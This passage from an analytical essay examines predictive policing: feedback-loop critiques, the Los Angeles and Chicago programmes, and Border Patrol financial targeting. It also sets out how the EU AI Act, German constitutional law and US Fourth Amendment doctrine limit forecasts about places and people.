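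In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these offences to the data for the following days. The extra offences widened the gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged and unflagged squares. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software predicts "future policing, not future crime".

This was a simulation, and the 20 per cent was an assumption. Critics also raised more specific objections, which Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*:

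- **People don't always take drugs at home, so an estimate based on where users live may be wrong.** Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens in private homes or at parties and nightclubs. She also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate.
- **PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests.** The Oakland data also contained reports that had not led to an arrest.
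- **PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime.** Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, his dissertation, also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company could predict drug crime.

The reply on feedback is convincing because the invented city shows that a chance difference in the records can start a loop. The third objection is more serious because burglaries and drug crimes get into police records in different ways.

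### Does the loop work for burglary?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) points out that most place-based tools use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. If such a tool has a feedback loop, it sends police to the places where people have asked for them.

Officers who drive through an area find drugs if they search people, but they don't normally discover burglaries that the victims had not noticed. If the patrol deters burglars, the number of reports falls and the next forecast ranks the area lower, so the feedback works in the opposite direction. PRECOBS forecasts only burglary in its standard form, so the Oakland result is weak evidence about it.

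Victims' reports are still not a neutral measure of crime. According to research reviewed by Isaac, Americans reported only about a third of property crimes to the police between 1973 and 2005, and non-white victims were less likely than others to report a crime. A British study found lower reporting among unemployed and low-income people. After Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, people in the city's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than researchers would otherwise have expected.

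Because of these gaps, software that uses victims' reports would underestimate crime in poorer and minority neighbourhoods. Fewer patrols would go there, the opposite of what happened in the Oakland simulation. Residents might be stopped less, but they would also have less protection from burglars. The one-third figure covers all property crime, and victims probably report burglary more often than petty theft, so the distortion may be smaller for burglary.

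More police can also lead to more reporting. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent larger police force was associated with a rise of about 1.5 per cent in the reporting rate for household thefts. In the invented city, 10 per cent more patrols would find 10 per cent more drug offences. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the loop for reported thefts is about a seventh as strong as the loop for drug offences.

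### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues also examined the question using real arrests from the trial in which Los Angeles patrols received boxes from either PredPol or a human analyst. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol.

The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The p-value was 0.70 for arrests across the divisions and 0.40 for those inside the boxes, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The total number of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and slightly lower on software days in the third.

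Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests on software days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's better choice of places, because its boxes also contained more crime. They compared arrests with the number of crimes in the boxes:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, software's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
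| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the software's boxes had fewer arrests per crime.

The trial is good evidence that PredPol did not make the racial make-up of arrests noticeably worse than the analysts' maps did, but it is not evidence that the arrests were fair to begin with. If analysts already sent patrols to minority neighbourhoods too often and the software did the same, there would be no difference in the trial's results. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for this.

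Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which about 24,000 are arrests. The researchers think it unlikely that stops rose while arrests stayed the same. But in the German trials, identity checks were the main burden on passers-by, and a study of arrests would miss most of them.

The trial lasted five and a half to eight months in each division and covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Its results are compatible with the Oakland simulation, which covered offences that police discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be justified for software that uses data on arrests, data on offences that police have more discretion to pursue, or personal information.

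Jerry Ratcliffe, who ran the Philadelphia experiment, defended place-based tools on similar grounds. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), he told the 2024 workshop that the tools should be compared with what police already do, not with "no policing". Before the software, a sergeant sent extra officers wherever he thought there would be trouble, and nobody could check his reasons. This defence is good when software replaces a sergeant's guesses, but weaker when forecasts lead to patrols that would not otherwise have taken place.

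### Arrests without convictions

A person-based forecast singles someone out by design, so the accuracy and fairness of its data matter more. Chicago's scores counted arrests whether or not a court had convicted the person. Suppose police arrested a 19-year-old for carrying a gun, and prosecutors dropped the case because the gun belonged to someone else in the car. The arrest would still have raised his score. If he had no other arrests in the four-year period, he would have had a score only because of this one.

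The Chicago Office of Inspector General warned that the programme may in effect have punished people for unproven offences, since a warning visit prompted by a score could expose them to harsher charges later. The office recommended that any future model distinguish arrests that led to convictions from those that didn't, and account for whether prosecutors had brought charges.

One objection to using only convictions is that court cases take a long time, so the model would miss the months after an arrest, when the risk of a shooting may be highest. Because of this delay, the office suggested treating the two kinds of arrest differently instead of ignoring arrests until a court had decided. It took no view on whether an arrest alone predicts involvement in a shooting.

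An arrest that never led to a conviction may well be useful for prediction. For example, a young man whom police wrongly suspected of a gang shooting may still live among people who shoot each other. That danger is a reason to offer him help rather than to charge him more severely the next time he is arrested.

The Los Angeles scheme required even less to list someone. According to the National Academies, its inspector general found that some people on the list had no points and were there because of informal referrals. A sizeable number had no arrests for violent or gun-related crimes.

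A burglary report names a suspect only if the victim has one, so PRECOBS can count unsolved burglaries without counting them against anyone.

### Finding out and objecting

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the South Side, and warned him not to commit further crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of roughly 400 people on the list and learned this only through the visit, as Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports.

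Most people with a score didn't receive even this notice. Posadas reports that police made just over 1,400 such visits between 2013 and 2016, when 287,404 people had scores above the level that was supposed to attract police attention. That is about one visit for every 200 people, and not all the visits were due to scores.

Someone who did find out they were on the list had little to challenge, because the police kept the formula secret. Posadas could not find out what, other than growing older, would lower a person's score or get them off the list. A man whose file contained someone else's arrest would have had to guess that the error existed and that it had affected his score. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, called the databases "secret" and said police should never have used them.

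Place-based forecasts don't give people much notice either. Police in the Swiss canton of Aargau have posted burglary warnings based on PRECOBS forecasts on Facebook, so residents can at least learn that their area is at risk. But someone officers stop on the street is unlikely to learn that the officers were there because of a forecast, and so can't object to it.

A single alert about a place makes no claim about anyone and expires after a week, so it matters less than months of alerts about the same neighbourhood. Residents there share an interest in knowing how often police come because of a forecast, which an individual complaint would not reveal. If police publish past forecasts, journalists and local councils can check which neighbourhoods they covered, as The Markup did with PredPol's.

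Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police asked the workshop whether people would prefer predictions "in people's heads" to a system whose data and rules others can examine. A written system is easier to examine, and Posadas and the Inspector General's office could find faults in Chicago's scores only because police had recorded the scores. But both reviews came years after the list began, and neither gave people with wrong scores a way to correct them.

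### A lasting label

A PRECOBS circle expires within days, but Chicago police could still see people's August 2016 scores in January 2019. During that time, a score could influence how an officer treated someone in situations unrelated to the original forecast.

Some police forces use threat scores to warn officers before they meet someone. According to Mourtgos, an officer who knows that a man has a high score may take extra precautions and may be more likely to use force. In Chicago this would have been particularly unfair to likely victims, whose scores looked the same as those of likely gunmen.

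Neighbourhoods can be labelled too. Officers may be more suspicious of residents of an area that police repeatedly describe as high-risk, but the label doesn't follow them across the city or appear in their arrest reports.

### Race and the Chicago scores

Yana Kunichoff and Patrick Sier reported in Chicago magazine in 2017 that more than half of the city's young Black men had a score. Their article, *The Contradictions of Chicago Police's Secretive List*, used data that police released that year.

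Since a single arrest was enough for a score, the figure mainly reflects how many young Black men Chicago's police had arrested. The Inspector General's office notes that the demographics of people with scores, including race, matched those of people arrested in the city. When half of a group has a score, police can learn almost nothing about a member of that group from the mere fact that he has one.

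The list's formula did not include race, so it could not add points for being Black, but it could still discriminate indirectly. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 young men in each of two racial groups carry drugs, and that police arrest 40 of those 100 in one group and ten in the other. A formula that counts drug arrests would give extra points to four times as many men per 1,000 in the first group.

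Leaving race out can also make a forecast less accurate. Ratcliffe told the workshop about an algorithm that forecast victims better when it included race, probably because race stood in for a history of discrimination and unequal access to resources. Its designers excluded race unless a user chose to include it, and Ratcliffe didn't know of anyone who had.

An uneven racial balance doesn't by itself prove that a forecast is wrong. In Philadelphia, more than 90 per cent of shooting victims were not white, so an accurate list of likely victims would be mostly non-white too. If the list brought people help, leaving some of them off for the sake of balance would harm them. This argument could justify a short list of people at very high risk of being shot, but not scoring everyone police had arrested, most of whom were at low risk.

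The argument also depends on the list bringing help. Posadas found little public evidence that police visits led to help. The police order that set up the visits mentioned opportunities for assistance, but also threatened "specific and cognizable penalties" for people who ignored the warning. The list also couldn't help gunshot victims whom police had never arrested, because they had no scores.

The Chicago Sun-Times found that only 22 per cent of people with the maximum score of 500 were the kind of repeat offenders the mayor and police chief blamed for the city's shootings. This supports the defenders' view that the scores could identify people who need protection, but weakens the case for using the same scores to choose people for prosecution.

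A person-based forecast can be much less intrusive if police never see it, as with the University of Chicago forecasts that go only to community groups. These forecasts still use sensitive data and single people out, but a mistake is more likely to lead to an unnecessary offer of help than to a police stop.

### Amnesty's case against both kinds

Amnesty International UK's February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, called for a ban on both kinds of tool. Amnesty found that at least 33 British police forces had used such tools, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces 'supercharging racism' with predictive policing*. Of these, 32 had used tools focused on places and 11 had used tools focused on people, so about ten had used both.

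Amnesty's main argument is that predictive policing creates a feedback loop. British police stop and search people in some communities more than in others, the results enter police files, and tools that use those files send officers back to the same communities. This is a strong objection to tools that use stop-and-search records or police intelligence, but a weaker one to a burglary map based on victims' reports, for the reasons Brantingham and colleagues give.

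The report also describes how predictive policing can burden people even if the police never stop them. People may avoid places or friends they know the police are watching, which restricts whom they can spend time with. Person-based tools seem worse in this respect, because a place-based tool can make people avoid a street but gives them less reason to avoid each other. Essex Police's knife crime model uses data on people's associates and treats mental health problems and drug use as signs of risk, so a friendship or an illness could count against someone.

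Amnesty also cites a hot spot tool that was wrong 80 per cent of the time, according to West Midlands Police's own figures. With that error rate, its forecasts, like PRECOBS alerts, may justify a patrol but not a search of the people the patrol passes.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which leads on British police use of AI, responded that the public would expect police to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, and that patrols in hot spots deter violence. It acknowledged that stop and search can be harmful, particularly to Black people, and pointed to a plan that requires forces to explain or reform any racial disparity in their use of powers. This is a reasonable defence of patrols, but the council's spokesperson did not defend forecasts about named people. The Home Office did not comment on the record to Computer Weekly.

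The public may be less worried than Amnesty. Mourtgos told the workshop about a large representative survey in which people generally supported police use of algorithms to predict crime. Such a survey mostly reflects the views of people whom police rarely stop, so it is a poor guide to how intrusive the tools are for the people they affect most.

Amnesty also asked for a public register of the tools and a clear way to challenge the decisions police make with them. Residents could learn from a register that their local force uses a hot spot map, which is most of what they need to know about the map. But a man in Essex could not use it to find out whether he has a score or which of his friends the score is based on.

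## Where the two kinds mix, and where the law draws the line

Amnesty wants lawmakers to ban both kinds of forecast, but the European Union has banned only some forecasts about people and left forecasts about places almost unregulated. Police forces in the EU therefore need to know which kind of tool they have, and this is not always obvious.

### Hard cases

Two questions help to classify a tool: what do police forecast, and who bears the police action?

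PRECOBS forecasts another burglary inside a circle, and anyone there may meet the extra patrols. Its comparison of break-in methods relies on a theory about a person, the professional burglar who comes back, but the forecast is still place-based because police do not need to know who he is. Suppose detectives suspect a particular man of a series of burglaries in which the thief drilled through the lock, and PRECOBS issues an alert after the latest one. Officers who patrol the circle are acting on a forecast about a place, but if they wait outside the man's flat instead, they are acting on a forecast about him, even though the software produced only a circle.

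A risk score for a home address is in effect a forecast about a person if only one person lives there. The smaller the area, the more a forecast singles out the people in it. No obvious threshold separates one home from a SKALA quarter of 400 households, though Baden-Württemberg tried to set one by requiring at least five households per unit.

The Los Angeles police combined both kinds of forecast in Operation LASER, which ran from 2011 to 2019. They marked zones with a lot of gun crime for extra patrols and kept a points list of people they considered dangerous. People in a zone met more patrols, and each police contact added a point to their total, so the forecast about places could move someone up the list.

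In the newest case, US Border Patrol units use financial data to pick drivers for local police to stop. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the units are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams.

Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises the investigation's main example. In May 2026, a Border Patrol analyst searched law enforcement databases and found what he called financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in one man's records. He also checked the man's criminal history and sent his findings to a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant. The sergeant stopped the man's car, officially because something obstructed its licence plate. Officers tested the man's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. Prosecutors later charged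 him with possessing marijuana, found in the car, with intent to distribute it.

The analyst's claim was about a named person, and that person was the target of the action, so the case is person-based on both questions. It is less clearly a forecast, because the police were looking for an offence already under way. No one outside the agency knows whether the analysts follow a set procedure. The agency refused to describe its targeting criteria and, as EPIC notes in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, has not explained how it got the financial records. 404 Media identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, and the agency would not say whether there are more.

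Border Patrol also uses data about places and times to choose particular drivers to stop. In November 2025, AP reported that the agency had a network of hidden licence plate readers and its own criteria for suspicious travel.

ELITE, a tool developed by Palantir and used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), works in the opposite direction, from people to places. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that it maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. Officers have also used it to find "target rich" areas. The Department of Homeland Security describes its output as standardised address data that should not be the principal basis for legally significant decisions. ELITE does not forecast crime, but it shows that police can make a map entirely from files on named people, and anyone in a marked area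 may then encounter officers.

| Case | What police forecast or estimate | Who bears the action |
|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS alert | Another burglary in the circle | Anyone in the circle |
| Score for a home address | Trouble at one home | The few people who live there |
| LASER zone | Gun crime in an area | Anyone in the zone |
| LASER list | Violence by a named person | That person |
| Border Patrol teams | A drug offence by a named driver | That driver |
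| ELITE area | Where many possible deportees live | Anyone in the area |

### Is the division tenable?

In *Policing the poor through space*, Gatti (2022) argues that place-based and person-based forecasts cannot be sharply distinguished, partly because they use interchangeable data. HART, a British model that forecasts whether people in custody will reoffend, has used their postcodes. The Dutch burglary map CAS uses information about people connected with an area, and five of its 19 indicators are purely economic, including average property values and the number of residents on benefits.

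The two approaches also share a history. The Chicago sociologists Shaw and McKay built their crime maps from offenders' home addresses rather than crime scenes. Ernest Burgess was prominent in both the study of urban areas and the early statistical prediction of individual behaviour. Later researchers on repeat victimisation suggested that hot spots with many repeat victims might help police find the worst offenders. Gatti concludes that both approaches direct police towards the same places and the same type of offender.

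He is right about the data and the history, and the LASER example supports him. But data and history don't determine what happens to a particular person. A PRECOBS forecast no longer applies to a man once he leaves the circle, whereas a Chicago score applied to him in every district. The two kinds of forecast still differ in whether they single out a person, even when both draw on the same files.

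This reply is weaker for someone who lives in an area that the software flags every week, because they can leave the circle only by moving house. The division between forecasts about places and forecasts about people is therefore a poor guide to the total burden, and a neighbourhood under constant patrol may have more to complain about than a man with a score that nobody looks up. The division is still useful to lawmakers, because a court can check whether a forecast names someone much more easily than it can measure a neighbourhood's burden.

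### The EU ban, element by element

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain forecasts about people in Article 5(1)(d). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells an AI system for this purpose, puts it into service or uses it. Both the developer and the police force can therefore break the law.
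2. The system assesses the risk of a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. Scoring thousands of people at once still counts.
3. The risk is that the person will commit a criminal offence.
4. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

According to the Act's recitals, the definition of an AI system does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Los Angeles points formula, which an officer could work out on paper, would therefore probably fall outside the ban, however crude its scores.

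The third condition excludes forecasts of who will become a victim. It also excludes administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations.

Most disputes will probably be about the fourth condition. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act's examples of traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The word "solely" could make the ban easy to avoid, since a developer could add one more fact to the formula. To prevent this, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

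The ban also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. An officer who already has a reasonable suspicion may therefore use software to help examine it, but not to produce the suspicion.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line. A system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably banned. A system that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating is probably banned too. But the Commission would allow police to use software that combines forecasts about places with number plate data on the cars of two people suspected of planning an armed robbery, where the suspicion arose from their part in dark web chats about buying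 weapons. This system mixes places and people as thoroughly as any of the hard cases, but it is legal because police already suspected the two people before using it.

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not cover forecasts about places, because they do not assess a specific individual. The Commission's example is a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime and helps police decide where to patrol. The ban can apply when police use a place's score to profile a person. Suppose software gives a district eight points out of ten. Police may send patrols there under the article. But if they add those eight points to the file of everyone who lives in the district and rank the residents by how likely they are to offend, the system counts as person-based, and it is banned if the ranking is based only on profiling.

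### PRECOBS and Chicago's list under the ban

PRECOBS falls outside the ban because it does not assess natural persons. The Commission's guidelines name it in a footnote to a passage on individual crime prediction, but only as an example of a crime prediction system. A later passage excludes forecasts of burglary by area from the ban. A force would lose this exemption if it combined the alerts with files on known burglars to predict which of them would offend next.

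How the ban would apply to a list like Chicago's is a matter of interpretation, because the programme was American and ended before the Act existed. The answer also depends on the version. Version 1 forecast only who would be killed, not who would commit an offence, so it would not be banned. Version 5 forecast who would be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, so at least part of each score estimated the person's risk of committing a crime.

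The harder question is whether version 5 relied solely on profiling. Its defenders could argue that gunshot injuries and arrests are objective, verifiable facts. They could also cite the Act's annex of high-risk systems, which are legal but regulated. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the annex includes systems that assess "past criminal behaviour of natural persons or groups", so the Act presumably does not ban all such systems.

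The case against the list seems stronger. The exception requires facts linked to a criminal activity that a human is already assessing. Chicago scored everyone arrested in a four-year period, whether or not anyone suspected them of planning a shooting. A drug arrest in 2013 is a verifiable fact, but it is not directly linked to a shooting that may happen in 2017. If an arrest led to no conviction, the only verified fact is that police arrested someone.

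The 2019 model, which raised a person's estimate if police had arrested him with high-risk people, also resembles the Commission's example of children rated on the basis of who their friends are. By contrast, the offender forecasts that the Commission treats as legal mostly concern people the police have detained or courts have convicted. A European force that used a list like version 5 to find likely offenders would therefore probably break the law, at least for people with only minor arrests. This is less certain for someone with recent convictions for gun violence.

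Having a commander review each score would not solve the problem, because the human assessment must already be based on facts about a crime. A commander who starts from the score has no such facts.

The Act also exempts systems that authorities use exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, criticises the Commission in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* for not explaining where national security ends and law enforcement begins. A developer that supplies the same tool for both purposes must comply with the Act, but a tool reserved for an intelligence service could make forecasts that would be illegal for the police.

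### The high-risk rules and their delay

Many forecasts about people that the Act does not ban fall into its high-risk category. For police, this category covers systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, those that assess the risk of offending but not solely by profiling, and those that profile people when police detect or investigate crimes. The model by Heller and colleagues, which forecasts gunshot injuries, would be high-risk if police used it, but would not fall under this heading if only community groups used it, independently of the police.

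High-risk rules would require developers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and make the system log its operation. Police would have to assign trained staff with authority to overrule the system or stop using it. Chicago's programme would have failed several of these requirements. Its training material was two versions out of date, nobody monitored who looked up scores, and the police had no copy of the algorithm.

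Crime maps are mostly exempt from these rules too. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the police categories do not cover the mapping of places. For example, they do not cover an AI system that rates the terrorism threat in a government district, because the rating applies equally to everyone there. The *Law Enforcement* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk also lists as exempt software that links burglaries by method, even if it uses descriptions of suspects, as long as its forecasts concern no particular individual. The PRECOBS catalogue clearly meets this condition.

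In the draft, the Commission also treats several AI components as one system when they jointly influence a decision about an individual. A European police force could not avoid the rules by buying a crime map and a scoring program separately and then feeding the map into the scores.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now start on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until August 2030 to comply. For now, a forecast about a named person is either banned under the Act or free of its high-risk duties, although data protection law still applies.

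No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under Article 5(1)(d) by early December 2026. In the best-known recent intervention in Europe, which was not made under that article, the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending. Staff used it about 44,000 times a year. FPF reports that an investigation had found errors in a quarter of cases, outdated data and breaches of privacy law. The ban would probably not have covered OxRec, because it assessed people already in the justice system.

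### Germany: what goes into the analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a different legal limit on 16 February 2023, two years before the EU ban took effect. It ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to run automated analyses across their databases. Police in Hesse were already doing so with a platform based on Palantir software.

The court started from the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say in how others use data about them. Police had legally collected each set of data for its own purpose. The court held that combining the sets was a new interference with the right, because the analysis could reveal things about a person that no single file contained. The files also include data on victims and witnesses, who have given police no reason to investigate them.

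How serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. A search that compares a few records is less serious than a complex analysis that looks for unknown connections or assesses how dangerous someone is. Serious interference requires an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or freedom. Hesse and Hamburg allowed the analysis as a general precaution against crime, without requiring such a danger, and the court found both provisions unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's at once and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

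The EU ban depends mainly on what a system predicts and on what basis, while the German judgment depends on what data the police analyse and what prompted the analysis. A place-based tool could therefore fail the German test. PRECOBS would probably pass easily, because it uses a small set of burglary data and produces no new information about any person. A crime map built from every database a force owns would be harder to justify, even if it showed only places. A list like Chicago's would very probably fail, because the police scored about 399,000 people without being prompted by any danger that concerned them in particular.

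### The United States: can a forecast justify a stop?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU ban, and the main limit on acting on a forecast comes from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. *United States v. Banderas-Gonzalez*, an appeal about a traffic stop near the Mexican border, repeats the Supreme Court's standard, "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting that person of a crime.

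A forecast about a place cannot create reasonable suspicion by itself, because it applies equally to everyone there. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in an area of expected crime is not enough to justify a stop, but that police could stop a man who ran away when he saw them in an area known for drug dealing. The place can therefore help justify a stop when the person's own behaviour is also suspicious.

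Courts consider all the circumstances. In *United States v. Sophia Moreno* (2023), an appeal court upheld a Border Patrol stop about 45 miles from the border on a route that smugglers often used. The court said the factors that can count include the characteristics of the area, earlier smuggling there, the driver's behaviour and the appearance of the vehicle. A crime map could supply evidence about the area, but a court would still want evidence about the car or the driver.

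The same court had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Hanson* (2005). An agent stopped people on a remote Montana road near the Canadian border in the early morning. Nearly an hour earlier, other agents had heard a vehicle drive past and turn around, and two cars had gone through a nearby town at high speed. The court found that these facts together did not amount to reasonable suspicion.

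Software that rated the road as high-risk at that hour might not have changed the result. If the rating came from the road's location and the time of day, it would only have repeated two facts the court had already considered.

Forecasts about people, unlike those about places, concern a particular person. But officers need to suspect that person of a crime he has committed, is committing or is about to commit, and most forecasts cover much longer periods. Suppose 30 per cent of the people on a list will take part in a shooting within 18 months. If each of them does so on only one day, the chance that a listed man will do it today is about 1 in 1,800. The forecast may justify a visit to offer him help, but it gives an officer almost no reason to search him this afternoon.

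Courts are also sceptical of stops based on a person's past. A legal blog summarised a 2019 decision by a federal court in Montana under the headline *D.Mont.: Criminal history and gang affiliation alone isn’t RS*, where "RS" means reasonable suspicion. A trooper had held two men for an hour and a half during a traffic stop. Criminal history and gang affiliation were among the main inputs to Chicago's version 5, so a score that merely combines them should not count for more than they do.

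Courts have not settled how much weight a well-tested forecast could add to other evidence. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), a federal appeal court considered a case in which officers patrolling a high-crime area of Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots and stopped several men walking nearby. The majority found the stop unlawful. In separate opinions, one judge defended predictive policing as a way to protect poor neighbourhoods, and others warned that it could excuse racial profiling. The outcome did not depend on a computer forecast, so the case did not decide how a court should treat one.

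The Montana stop did not raise the question, because an obstructed licence plate is itself a reason to stop a car. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer's real motive does not make a traffic stop unlawful. Police used the financial analysis to choose which driver to look for, and the plate gave them the legal basis for the stop.

Gizmodo calls this parallel construction, in which investigators start from secret information and then build a separate, ordinary-looking case. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated". His objection is stronger if police prolong the stop, because once officers have dealt with the plate, they need a new reason to keep the driver there. If they can point to signs of another offence at the roadside, such as intoxication, they may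 never have to defend the analysis in court.

EU police who copied the method would face a different legal test. In one of the Commission's examples, a company analyses banking transactions, communications and location data for police to predict who may be a human trafficker. This could be illegal if the other conditions are met. The Border Patrol analyst's work looks similar, but the ban would cover such work only if an AI system made the assessment, and the agency has not disclosed what software the analyst used.
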